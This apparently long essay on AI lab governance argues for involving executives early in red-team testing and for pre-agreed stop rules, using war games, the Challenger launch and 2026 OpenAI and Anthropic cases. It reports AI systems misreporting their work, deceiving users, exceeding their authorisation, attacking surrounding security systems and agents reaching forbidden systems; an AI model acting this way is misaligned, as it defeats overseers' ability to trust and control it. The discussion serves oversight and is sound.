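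### Two war games with senior players

In September 1964 the Pentagon ran Sigma II-64, a game about American escalation in Vietnam. It was part of a series that ran from 1962 to 1967 and, as War on the Rocks recounts, drew senior officials. The players in Sigma II-64 included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, and Generals Earle Wheeler and Curtis LeMay. The games in the series repeatedly suggested that the United States could not win by bombing alone, keep the war limited or control how it escalated.

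The Hoover Institution credits the Sigma series with predicting when the bombing campaign would start and when US Marines would land at Da Nang. Both happened in March 1965, six months after Sigma II-64. Senior officials had taken part in a game in which the policy failed, but the government still went ahead with it.

One possible reason is that President Lyndon Johnson, who made the decision, did not play. A discouraging result would have had to reach him through his advisers, and some of it would have been lost along the way. But Bundy did play, and he recommended sustained bombing in a memo to Johnson on February 7, 1965. He admitted that its chances of success might be anywhere between 25% and 75%, but argued that "even if it fails, the policy will be worth it". He understood the danger but thought that letting South Vietnam fall without a fight would be worse, and it isn't obvious that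 more play would have changed his mind.

The Pentagon ran the next summer's game differently. According to the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report*, the players ranked from lieutenant colonel to major general, with civilians of equivalent grade, and senior officials then discussed a video summary. The game ran from July 26 to 30, 1965. On July 28 Johnson announced that US forces in Vietnam would grow from 75,000 to 125,000, so any senior discussion of the completed game came too late for that decision. A video summary saves senior people most of a week, but it can inform a decision only if they see it beforehand.

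In *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012), the strategist Paul Bracken writes that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, themselves took part in Proud Prophet, a June 1983 game about war between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the game, limited nuclear strikes led to an all-out exchange that would have killed half a billion people. According to Bracken, the shock led officials to abandon several ideas about fighting a limited nuclear war.

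That account may give the game too much credit. Ronald Reagan wrote in October 1983 that *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, had left him greatly depressed, and in November a NATO exercise alarmed Soviet commanders. Either event could have pushed American policy the same way. The popular version also relies heavily on Bracken's account of what Weinberger and Vessey did.

Even if Bracken is right, senior people played in both games, so their presence can't explain why only one changed policy. A more likely explanation is how much officials had to give up to act on the result. In 1983 they could revise plans for a war that nobody was fighting, but in 1965 they would have had to accept the likely loss of an ally. By analogy, a lab should expect an executive who has watched a test to fund better monitoring more readily than to postpone a launch that is a week away. This is a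 guess from two famous cases, but it fits what OpenAI's executives reportedly told the two employees about the release schedule.

### The executive's part in the launch plan

An executive who skipped the red-team session was probably busy with the launch. They may have decided what the product should do, watched many demos, agreed to the launch date and promised it to customers. If people value what they help make, the executive values the launch, which is threatened by a safety test that other people made.

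Barry Staw's experiment on escalating commitment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), makes this more worrying. Staw asked 240 business students to play the financial vice president of a company. Half chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research and development, and the rest learned that someone else had already chosen. All of them then read that the chosen division had since done either well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two.

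The students who had made the first choice and learned that it had gone badly gave the failing division about $13 million on average. Each of the other groups gave the chosen division less than $10 million. Bad news made people invest more in a decision they had made themselves.

Staw's students had no money in the company, so responsibility alone was enough to produce the effect. A lab executive also has bonuses, competitors and investors to consider. These would be reasons to launch even if the executive had played no part in planning it, so a refusal to delay doesn't prove escalating commitment. A safety finding also differs from the bad news in Staw's experiment because it usually concerns harm that hasn't happened yet. That may make it less threatening to the person responsible, but it also makes it easier to explain away.

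Such attachment has limits. In August 2026, OpenAI's leaders paused work on Astra, their most capable model, even though they had good reason to feel committed to it. But they were applying a threshold the company had already set, so the case is better evidence that written rules work than that people who have planned a launch stay open-minded.

A lab could test the argument by comparing an executive who set a launch date with a successor who inherited it. If the successor were more willing to delay after the same kind of finding, responsibility for the plan would be a likely reason. If both refused, commercial pressure or honest disagreement would be more likely explanations. New executives differ from old ones in other ways, so the lab would need several cases before it could conclude much.

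In the meantime, it would be sensible to assume the effect is real and involve executives early. An executive who spends two hours a week on a launch for three months has put in about 26 hours, and a two-hour visit to the red team in the final week does little to offset that. The same visit has much less to offset if it happens before anyone has announced a date. If only one senior person can take part in the testing, the lab should prefer someone who has authority over the launch but did not set its date.

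### Three ways for an executive to take part

Taking part can mean anything from attending an early planning meeting to spending an afternoon attacking the model. For comparison, the table also includes the usual alternative, reading the report. The times are rough estimates for a single important test.

| What the executive does | Executive's time | What it adds | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps to frame the questions | Two one-hour meetings before testing | The result bears on a decision the executive expects to make | The executive narrows or softens the test |
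| Watches a live session | Two to three hours | The executive sees how a failure develops and how testers judge it | A short session without failures reassures too much |
| Tries the attack | Half a day, with a tester present | The executive learns how much skill the attack takes | A beginner's failure looks like a safe model |
| Reads a report | Half an hour | It covers every result, including rare ones | The executive skims it or misses what testers know but can't fully write down |

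Having executives help frame the questions has the best evidence behind it, though none of it comes from AI labs. It gives them the kind of small but real influence that worked in the forecasting experiments, and it resembles the involvement that Johnson and colleagues linked to the use of evaluations. Preskill and Jones (2009) offer practical advice on involving stakeholders in the design of evaluations, in a report for the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, an American health charity.

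A framing meeting can also reveal that a test is missing. OpenAI had no sycophancy test before it released an overly sycophantic GPT-4o update, so an executive could have watched every scheduled evaluation without seeing a score for the problem. Testers could ask the executive which harms would change their mind about a launch, then check whether the test plan covers them. Testers should also ask which dangers the executive finds implausible, because the executive will most resist findings about those.

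Executives gain most from watching a test when the danger lies in a sequence of actions. A summary might describe agents communicating through an internal software service, which sounds like a technical fault. An executive who watches one agent ask for help, get a file from another agent and use it to reach a forbidden system is more likely to see why restarting the service won't be enough. A replay of the logs works as well as a live run for this purpose, and testers can be sure it will contain the behaviour.

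If an executive with no training tries an attack and gets the model to give dangerous instructions within twenty minutes, they learn something about the safeguards that a percentage may not convey. A failed attempt teaches them very little, because a skilled attacker might succeed in five minutes. The tester should therefore take over after the executive's attempt and show what an expert can do.

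Involving executives also takes testers' time. A polished demonstration can occupy a small team for a day or more, and a lab under pressure to launch may take that time out of testing. Few labs could justify a demonstration for every finding. Labs would do better to involve an executive in framing each major round of tests, send a report on every result, and reserve live sessions or replays for the few findings that could delay a launch.

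### Keeping executives from distorting the test

An executive who helps design a test can weaken it, perhaps without meaning to. They might call a scenario unrealistic, ask for a narrower definition of harm, or suggest that testers use only the tools an ordinary customer would have. Any of these requests may be fair, but a run of changes that all make the model more likely to pass is a warning sign, especially if they come after early results.

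The forecasting research suggests giving people limited control as a remedy. In their final experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues compared people who could adjust a model's forecasts freely with people who could move each one by at most 10 points. When participants later chose how to forecast, those who used the limited adjustment were off by an average of 17.9 points, compared with 20.3 for those who used unlimited adjustment and 24.5 for those who ignored the model. Participants were about as satisfied with limited adjustment as with unlimited adjustment.

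A lab can limit an executive's influence in a similar way. The executive may add questions but not remove any, and may comment on the scoring but not change it. Testers record each change with its date, who asked for it and why, and accept no more changes once testing starts. If the executive thinks a scenario is unrealistic, the testers can run it anyway and report the objection beside the result.

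Testers may also defer to the executive. Few people enjoy telling a senior colleague in person that a product is dangerous, and a tester who hopes for promotion may call an alarming result "borderline". One sign of deference is that testers' judgements move towards the executive's view after the executive has spoken, but this shift is much harder to detect if nobody wrote down the earlier judgements.

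Each tester should therefore record a rating and a sentence of explanation before any discussion. The executive should speak last and have no part in the testers' appraisals. The debriefing could be modelled on the Pentagon's games. The *SIGMA I-66 Final Report*, on a senior-level game in September 1966, contains a transcript of the senior players' critique and extracts from a separate "action-level" critique. Holding two discussions gives junior people a chance to disagree, and comparing the records would show whether they did.

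False reassurance is the easiest of these risks to overlook, because the session seems to have gone well. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who learned them by sampling outcomes. One problem offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was chosen by 36% of those who read the odds and 72% of those who sampled.

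Part of the reason was that people sampled so little. They typically drew about 15 outcomes in all before choosing, so many saw the large loss rarely or never. They also gave more weight to recent draws. An executive who spends an afternoon with a model is in the same position, except that the losses are rarer and more serious.

If each attempt independently has the same probability *p* of producing a dangerous failure, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An executive who watches 30 attempts has a 74% chance of seeing no failure if the model fails dangerously once in 100 attempts, and a 97% chance if it fails once in 1,000. Even at the lower rate, a service handling a million such requests a day would produce about 1,000 dangerous failures. The executive would need to watch about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs 1%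 of the time.

Thirty attempts without a failure don't rule out a failure rate of 9%. Attackers also refine the approaches that nearly work instead of sampling at random, so their success rate may be far higher than the one an executive sees.

A session may have falsely reassured an executive who later argues, "I tried for an hour and couldn't break it." Testers can prevent some of this by writing down beforehand how likely the session is to show a failure. If a failure is unlikely, they should replay a recorded one and state how many attempts it took to find. Without that number, a dramatic failure chosen from 50,000 attempts could frighten an executive more than the danger warrants.

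Watching a test can also make an executive distrust it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. They avoided the algorithm even after seeing it outperform the human. Labs often use automated graders to decide whether a model's answer was harmful. An executive who sees a grader flag a harmless recipe may dismiss all its other results, including a serious finding that human experts have confirmed. Before the session starts, testers should tell executives the grader's known error rate and how often human reviewers disagree with one another.

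A lab could test whether watching a replay of the testing changes its own executives' decisions. For each finding serious enough to need a decision, it could choose at random whether the responsible executive watches a replay or only reads the report, then record whether they delay the launch, add a safeguard or change nothing. Asking them whether they found the session useful would measure how much they liked it, not whether it affected their decision.

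A lab with 40 findings a year could test each version on only 20. If reading alone led to a change in 30% of cases, the replay would have to raise that to about 73% for the lab to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Participation has rarely had so large an effect in ordinary workplaces. Several labs would need to pool their results, or one lab would need to run the trial for years, before a disappointing result could show that the sessions were a waste of time.

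## Agreeing before the test which results will stop the work

An executive who has watched a test and accepts its result still has to decide whether to delay the launch. If nobody has agreed what such a result should lead to, the testers have to persuade the executive to delay as the launch date approaches. A stop rule is a statement, agreed before a test, of which results will pause or block the activity, so that this argument takes place earlier.

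### Why the argument goes differently afterwards

Suppose a lab's executives decide in March that a model may falsely claim to have finished its work on at most 2% of tasks. They don't yet know how the next model will score, so they can treat the limit as a question of policy. If they first discuss it in June, when the model has scored 3% and the launch is eight days away, they are deciding whether to give up that launch, and 3% may not seem very different from 2%.

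Executives have some good reasons to hesitate to delay a launch as the date approaches. By June, customers have made plans and the lab has paid for advertising, so a delay would cost more than it would have in March. But the money spent on training the model shouldn't count, because the lab can't recover it whether it launches or not. Staw's experiment, in which business students gave more money to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves, suggests that executives will count it anyway.

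A stop rule also makes a bad result binding unless someone can justify continuing. This matters because safety evidence is often ambiguous, and when it is, whoever has the burden of proof tends to lose. Axios reported that OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the hacking test on June 27. If the company had agreed beforehand that unauthorised contact between agents would end a run, the staff would have needed a reason to keep it going.

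Some evidence from medicine suggests that committing to an outcome in advance changes results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Around 2000, researchers had to start registering their main outcome before the trial, so they could no longer pick whichever outcome looked best. Other things about the trials changed over the same decades, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

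### What a usable rule contains

A rule such as "we will not launch an unsafe model" leaves the lab to debate, after the test, what counts as unsafe. The table lists what a lab needs to decide, with an invented rule for a coding agent.

| Part | What the lab decides | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | What testers count, and how | The share of 500 coding tasks in which the model reports work it did not do, as judged by two reviewers |
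| Threshold | Which result triggers the rule | More than 2% |
| Default action | What happens if nobody intervenes | The launch stops, and testers keep studying the model in isolation |
| Deadline | When the result is due, and what happens if it is late | Ten working days before launch; without a result, the launch waits |
| Who may overrule | One named person | The chief scientist, who did not set the launch date |
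| What they must write | The reasons for an exception | Why the risk is acceptable, what evidence would change that view, and when the exception expires |

The number of tasks matters as much as the threshold. A model that misreports its work 3% of the time ought to fail this test. With 100 tasks it would pass 42% of the time by luck, and with 500 tasks about 11% of the time. The rule should also specify how many attempts count. If the product team may rerun the 100-task version with fresh tasks and keep the best of three results, the same model has about an 80% chance of passing.

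The deadline protects against slow testing as well as late reporting. Without it, giving the testers too little time or computing power helps a team that wants to launch, because an unfinished test can't produce a bad result.

A rule written before the test can't cover a danger that nobody foresaw. A lab can partly make up for this by pausing the work whenever staff can't explain a serious alert within a set time. OpenAI has required this since August 2026, with a limit of 30 minutes. But most surprises will still need judgement, and meeting every written threshold doesn't show that a model is safe.

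### The night before Challenger

On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, tried to stop the next morning's launch of Challenger. Forecasters expected a freezing night in Florida. The engineers worried about the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the joints between booster segments. Cold rubber is slower to spring back and fill a gap.

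At 8:45 that evening the engineers, in Utah, joined a conference call with NASA managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, presented their recommendation not to launch unless the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. The O-rings had been at that temperature on the coldest previous flight, in January 1985, and Thiokol had found its worst case of gas leaking past the seals after that flight. The engineers predicted that the O-rings would be at 29°F in the morning.

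NASA's managers reasonably objected that gas had also leaked past the seals on a flight at 75°F, so cold was clearly not the only cause. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, added that NASA had no launch criterion for joint temperature, and that Thiokol was proposing to create one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said that the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

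Mulloy's complaint about timing is a good argument for setting such limits early. Thiokol and NASA had known for a year about the damage on the cold flight. If they had agreed on a minimum seal temperature in 1985, nobody would have had to defend a 53°F limit over the telephone at night.

They did have one temperature limit, because Thiokol had qualified the booster for use between 40°F and 90°F. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, cited that range to challenge the engineers' limit of 53°F. The forecast of 29°F was below both limits, but some of those on the call thought the 40°F limit applied to the propellant, which cools slowly, and not to the seals. The limit didn't help them decide that night because they hadn't agreed which part of the booster it applied to.

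Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president in charge of the boosters, asked for five minutes to talk privately with colleagues, but they took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again and gave up when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, Mason and two other managers then agreed to recommend a launch without polling the engineers.

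Kilminster read out the new recommendation, which described the temperature evidence as inconclusive, and sent NASA a signed copy. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, kept arguing for a delay. Challenger broke up the next morning, 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

Nobody had produced new flight data between the two recommendations. Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to show that a booster was ready to fly, but that night he and his colleagues had ended up trying, and failing, to prove that it wouldn't work.

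The records needed for a fuller comparison already existed. Investigators later compared all the earlier flights whose seals Thiokol had inspected. O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the seven damaged flights including all four of the coldest ones would have been about 1 in 300. The evidence is a little weaker than that figure implies, because the investigators chose where to divide the flights after seeing the results, but it is still far better than a comparison of two damaged flights, one cold and one warm.

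Because Hardy refused to overrule the contractor, the launch was off by default for about half an hour. Thiokol's managers then withdrew the objection themselves, so NASA's managers didn't have to override it. A stop rule should therefore state what has to change before work resumes, such as a repair or a new test result. Otherwise everyone who wants the launch will pressure the person who can lift the stop.

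### Pressure on the night, or years of accepting the damage

President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. The commission also found that the officials with final authority over the launch never heard about the engineers' original recommendation.

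In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that the managers who turned the engineers down were following the rules as everyone there understood them, not knowingly gambling with the crew's lives. Engineers and managers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, analysed the damage each time and decided that the risk was acceptable. As shuttles kept coming home, they came to expect damage that had once surprised them, a process Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance. They also worked in a culture where people were expected to back every recommendation with numbers, and on January 27 the engineers had little to offer beyond their judgement.

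NASA had a stop rule in place before the Challenger accident, but shuttles kept flying. In 1985, after an O-ring failed to seal on an April flight, Marshall placed a launch constraint on the boosters. No shuttle was supposed to fly until somebody had fixed the problem or formally justified flying with it. Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row before Challenger's last. The commission criticised the waivers and found that the top launch officials had not known about them. Vaughan replied that waiving a constraint was a routine, documented procedure and that Mulloy had used it as intended.

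The commission's explanation implies that a temperature limit nobody at Marshall or Thiokol could waive that night might well have saved the crew. But if Vaughan is right, the people writing that limit in 1985 would have grown used to damaged seals, and might have set it too low or waived it as Mulloy waived the constraint. Both explanations seem partly true. Mason's remark about hats is hard to explain without pressure to please NASA, but the six waivers show that people had come to accept the problem long before that night.

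A lab can guard against both. A manager responsible for the launch date shouldn't be able to waive the rule, and each waiver should expire after one launch. Any further waiver of the same rule should need approval from someone more senior, who also gets a list of the earlier ones, because even six in a row are easy to miss when each looks routine.

### Why OpenAI paused work on Astra

OpenAI's threshold for Critical hacking ability is one of the few published stop rules that a company has had to apply to its own leading model. As OpenAI restated it in September 2026, a model can reach Critical in two ways. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them, all without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

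The threshold explains only part of that summer's pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gives two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might be Critical. Right after the incident, the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. The accident also led it to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, which is the best-known part of the pause. OpenAI later wrote that these two weeks followed the incident and covered some of Astra's training.

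When OpenAI decided on August 7 that it could not rule out a Critical rating, it began requiring monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, and it stopped Astra work that did not meet its new security standard. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported that a significant number of the stopped jobs were still waiting and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. It restarted that run on August 28.

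In one respect OpenAI applied its rule more strictly than it had to, because it acted when it could not rule out the rating, without waiting to confirm it. The evidence it eventually published was strong but left room for argument. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, but its training data might have included some of those flaws. Staff therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, a widely used piece of browser software, that had become public more recently. On this test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In assessments led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. A company that wanted to avoid the rating could still have argued that one browser and one operating system do not amount to "many" systems.

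OpenAI wrote that the pause also involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company was preparing for an expected stock market listing at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks.

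It is harder to say how much of this the rule caused. OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company, and state attorneys general were asking questions, so its leaders had other reasons to look careful. Sam Altman explained on X that the company had always said it would act "if we felt" that capabilities were outstripping safety, which describes a judgement by executives rather than a threshold. A Critical rating at a time with no recent accident or outside scrutiny would be a better test of the rule.

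The conditions for ending the pause were also much vaguer than the conditions for starting it. When OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, it also judged its safeguards good enough for release. It had evidence for that judgement. Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tests of whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a hard task, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI did not state what refusal rate would have been too low. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

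The rule therefore held in that a rating led to safeguards and some delay, but OpenAI's executives still chose the safeguards and the length of the delay.

### A cancelled launch without a published pass mark

Less than four weeks after that release, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed the decision after The Wall Street Journal reported it on September 28, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that Jain described high levels of deception, and that the model went beyond its instructions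 without checking back.

This case is in one way more impressive than the August pause, because nobody had rated the model's behaviour catastrophic and the launch was only weeks away, shortly after a planned developer conference. In early 2025 OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress, but by September 2026 a bad result on deception helped stop a flagship product.

But no outsider can tell whether OpenAI was applying a stop rule or making a sensible decision after seeing the results. In the statements that Stanciuc and Ray quote, Jain spoke of a bar but gave no score or pass mark. OpenAI already had suitable measures. Its safety report on the earlier model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), covers obeying restrictions and deceiving users, including tests with coding tasks and a broken search tool. OpenAI could have announced in early September that it would not launch a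 successor that did worse on these tests.

OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 in November, shows why that would have been useful. OpenAI said in its safety report that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work (Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). The company seems to have examined this problem specifically, since its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception".

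GPT-6.1 was held back partly because it misreported its work, yet GPT-6.2 went on sale even though it was worse than GPT-6 at one kind of honest reporting. The two decisions may be consistent, since GPT-6.1 also overstepped its authorisation and its misreporting may have been far more serious. But without a threshold published in advance, readers can't check and have to trust that the standard didn't change between September and November.

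One cancelled launch doesn't show how OpenAI treats findings in general. Days later David Robinson, who had led transparency work on its safety team, resigned and wrote that the company was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". OpenAI replied that it is making sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

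### How Anthropic changed its own rule

Anthropic's original policy came closer than most to a complete stop rule because it required the company to pause. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a version it described as a voluntary framework. According to the Indian news site Firstpost, the company confirmed that it would no longer keep its commitment to pause training or delay new models when their abilities outpaced its safety measures. It blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

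Anthropic's argument deserves consideration, because a rule that binds only one company in a race can be a bad rule. If a careful developer pauses while less careful ones carry on, the less careful ones may end up with the most capable models, and the pause may have made everyone less safe. Anthropic included an appendix on commitments related to competitors in the new policy, so it was trying to deal with this problem directly.

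Still, Anthropic had competitors in 2023, when it made the original commitment. The argument about rivals could also apply at almost any time, since a leading lab will nearly always have some. Zvi wrote that Anthropic had basically given up hard commitments in favour of "reasonable-to-us arguments" that the benefits of a release exceed the risks. That brings back the kind of debate a stop rule is meant to avoid.

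The timing also raises doubt, because Anthropic was already struggling that month to rule out that a model had reached its threshold on automating AI research. No public evidence shows that it dropped the duty to pause because a particular model was about to trigger it. But companies are most likely to want a rule changed when it is about to constrain them, and outsiders can't easily tell that motive from an honest change of mind.

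Amending a rule does more damage than overruling it once. An executive who overrules a finding leaves a record, and the rule still applies to the next model. After an amendment, the same kind of finding may no longer trigger anything. Amendments are frequent. The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy lists four versions from the policy's first 29 months and five between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Some of these changes added oversight, such as the role for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so a ban on amendments would be a mistake.

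A lab could let stricter rules take effect immediately, but make looser ones wait 90 days and apply only to models whose testing has not begun. It could also require a body that doesn't answer to the chief executive to approve the looser rules. Current law requires less. California's SB 53 allows large developers to weaken their safety frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

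By August 2026, the two companies had partly switched positions. While OpenAI was holding back training runs, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios. Anthropic may have been right about its models, but its old policy would have required it to show that its protections met a standard it had set before it knew the results.

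### What false alarms cost

Executives have a serious objection to stop rules because most alarms may be false. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 launches are dangerous, and a test catches 40 of them but wrongly flags 95 of the 950 safe ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous launches | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe launches | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The test is fairly accurate, since it catches 80% of the dangerous launches and clears 90% of the safe ones. But there are so many safe launches that only 40 of the 135 flags, or about 30%, are right. An executive who complains that most of the testers' alarms are false would therefore be correct.

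Stopping for every flag may still be worthwhile. It would delay 135 launches, 40 of them dangerous, so the benefit exceeds the cost if delaying a dangerous launch prevents harm worth more than 135/40, or about 3.4, times the cost of a delay. If a delay costs $20 million, the rule is worthwhile as long as each dangerous launch would do more than about $68 million of harm. A model that could help someone attack a power grid could easily do that much harm, but one that is sometimes rude to customers probably wouldn't.

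The result depends heavily on how common danger is. If only 10 launches in 1,000 are dangerous, the same test catches 8 and wrongly flags 99. About 7% of its flags are then right, and the harm must exceed 13 times the cost of delay to justify stopping a flagged launch. This threshold also depends on the delay removing the danger. If the lab fixes only half of the dangerous models it stops, the required ratio doubles.

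The lab bears nearly all the cost of a delay, but much of the harm would fall on other people. If the lab expects to bear only a fifth of the harm, stopping makes commercial sense only when the total harm is at least about 17 times the cost of the delay. An executive could therefore correctly calculate that a stopping rule is bad for the company, and reject it even though it would be good for everyone else.

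A less disruptive default action answers much of the objection. Suppose the first flag triggers a two-day pause for a second, more careful test, and only a second failure triggers a two-week delay. If the second test catches nine in ten of the dangerous launches that reach it and wrongly flags one in ten of the safe ones, it will confirm 36 dangerous launches and about 10 safe ones. Nearly 80% of the long delays are then justified. The lab loses about 900 days in total, compared with 1,890 if it delayed all 135 launches for two weeks. However, four more dangerous launches get through, and perhaps more if both tests miss the same problems.

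No lab knows its own numbers this well, because it launches too few models to estimate them and never sees what a stopped launch would have done. The testers and the executive can still write down before the test how bad they think the harm would be compared with a delay. If the testers think it would be 100 times as bad and the executive thinks it would be twice as bad, they will disagree about whether to stop even if both fully trust the test.

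## Writing the finding for people who were not there

Testers and executives can only compare their estimates of harm if both know what the testers found. Executives have time to attend very few tests, so they learn about most findings from a page or two of writing. No report can convey all of a tester's tacit knowledge, but testers can convey much more of it by writing differently.

### Why knowledge gets stuck inside a company

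Companies often struggle to copy a good idea from one department to another. In *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, Szulanski (1996) studied 122 attempts to transfer 38 practices, such as software development procedures, within eight companies, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. For each attempt, he sent questionnaires to the unit that already had the practice, the unit adopting it and a third party. He got 271 back, a response rate of 61%.

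Some questions measured how difficult the transfer was, including delays, overspending and unexpected problems. Others measured nine possible barriers, such as a lack of motivation on either side. Szulanski then combined the barriers into one score and the difficulties into another, choosing the weights that made the two scores correlate most closely. A larger weight means that a barrier mattered more. The correlation between the two scores was 0.87.

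The recipient's lack of absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise the value of new knowledge, take it in and use it, had the largest weight, 0.53. Causal ambiguity, where people can't say exactly why a practice works, had a weight of 0.34. An arduous relationship, where the two units are distant and find it hard to communicate, had a weight of 0.33. The recipient's lack of motivation had a weight of only 0.18, and the source's had 0.05.

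Szulanski's study is better evidence about people who want to share knowledge than about executives who fail to act on findings. Among people who want to share, a lack of understanding does seem to be a bigger obstacle than unwillingness, but the same may not be true of executives. Szulanski chose companies that had strong incentives to share practices and were already trying to. He also acknowledged that aborted transfers were hard to find, so a unit that flatly refused a practice would probably be missing from his data. An executive who understands a finding and launches anyway is much like that missing unit.

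The results are also less solid because many people skipped the questions about outcomes, leaving only 87 of the 271 questionnaires for the main analysis. When Szulanski dropped those questions, he could use 142, and the same three barriers ranked highest.

### The same barriers between a red team and an executive

If a red team reports that 4% of its attacks succeeded, an executive who has never seen such a figure can't tell whether it is alarming. The testers can help by including the current model's rate, the limit the lab agreed beforehand and an example of what a successful attacker obtained. One of Szulanski's questions about absorptive capacity was whether people knew who could help with problems, so the report should also name a tester the executive can call.

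Testers often know what a model does without knowing why. An executive may take "we don't know the cause" to mean "we aren't sure it happens". Testers should state separately how confident they are that the behaviour occurs and how confident they are in their explanation of it. They shouldn't wait for an explanation before reporting, since finding one may take longer than the time left before launch.

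The relationship between a red team and an executive is harder to repair in a single report. If the team writes only when something is wrong, its first message may be a request to delay a launch, and the executive can't tell whether the team raises the alarm every month or once in three years. Short regular notes, including some that report good results, would give the executive something to compare the request with.

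People can talk often and still misunderstand each other. *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (Carlile, 2004) describes three kinds of boundary between specialists, each needing a different way of sharing knowledge. The table applies these three boundaries to a red team's report.

| What the two sides lack | How it might look at a lab | What they need to do |
|---|---|---|
| A common language | The executive doesn't know what the team counts as a successful attack | Transfer the knowledge, with terms defined |
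| A common meaning | The executive hears "warmer" as praise and the tester means it as a warning | Translate, using examples of the model's answers |
| Common interests | The executive has promised a launch date that the finding threatens | Negotiate, and be ready to change the plan |

Carlile calls the last of these transforming knowledge, because people may have to give up methods that have served them well. In *The Dynamics of Firm Knowledge and Competitive Advantage* (2004), he warned against treating a conflict of interests as if transferring information would resolve it. In his example, General Electric began in the 1990s to sell jet engines at cost and make its money from servicing them. That required engines that were easy to service, so the company let maintenance staff press design engineers for changes. Its rival Pratt & Whitney bought service companies but didn't redesign its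 engines, and it usually lost money servicing them.

Carlile used this one case to illustrate a theory he already held, so it is weak evidence that his remedy works. But a red team at a lab could plausibly make the mistake by rewriting its report five times for an executive who understood the first version but objects to the delay.

### How OpenAI released a model that "felt" off

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 may have involved a failure of meaning, a conflict of interests or both. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed it in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, for which The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They reported that by that April, the share of people returning to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure of success.

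Engineers had built many versions of the update. They picked a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety and tried those on some users. Users clearly preferred the answers from a version that staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

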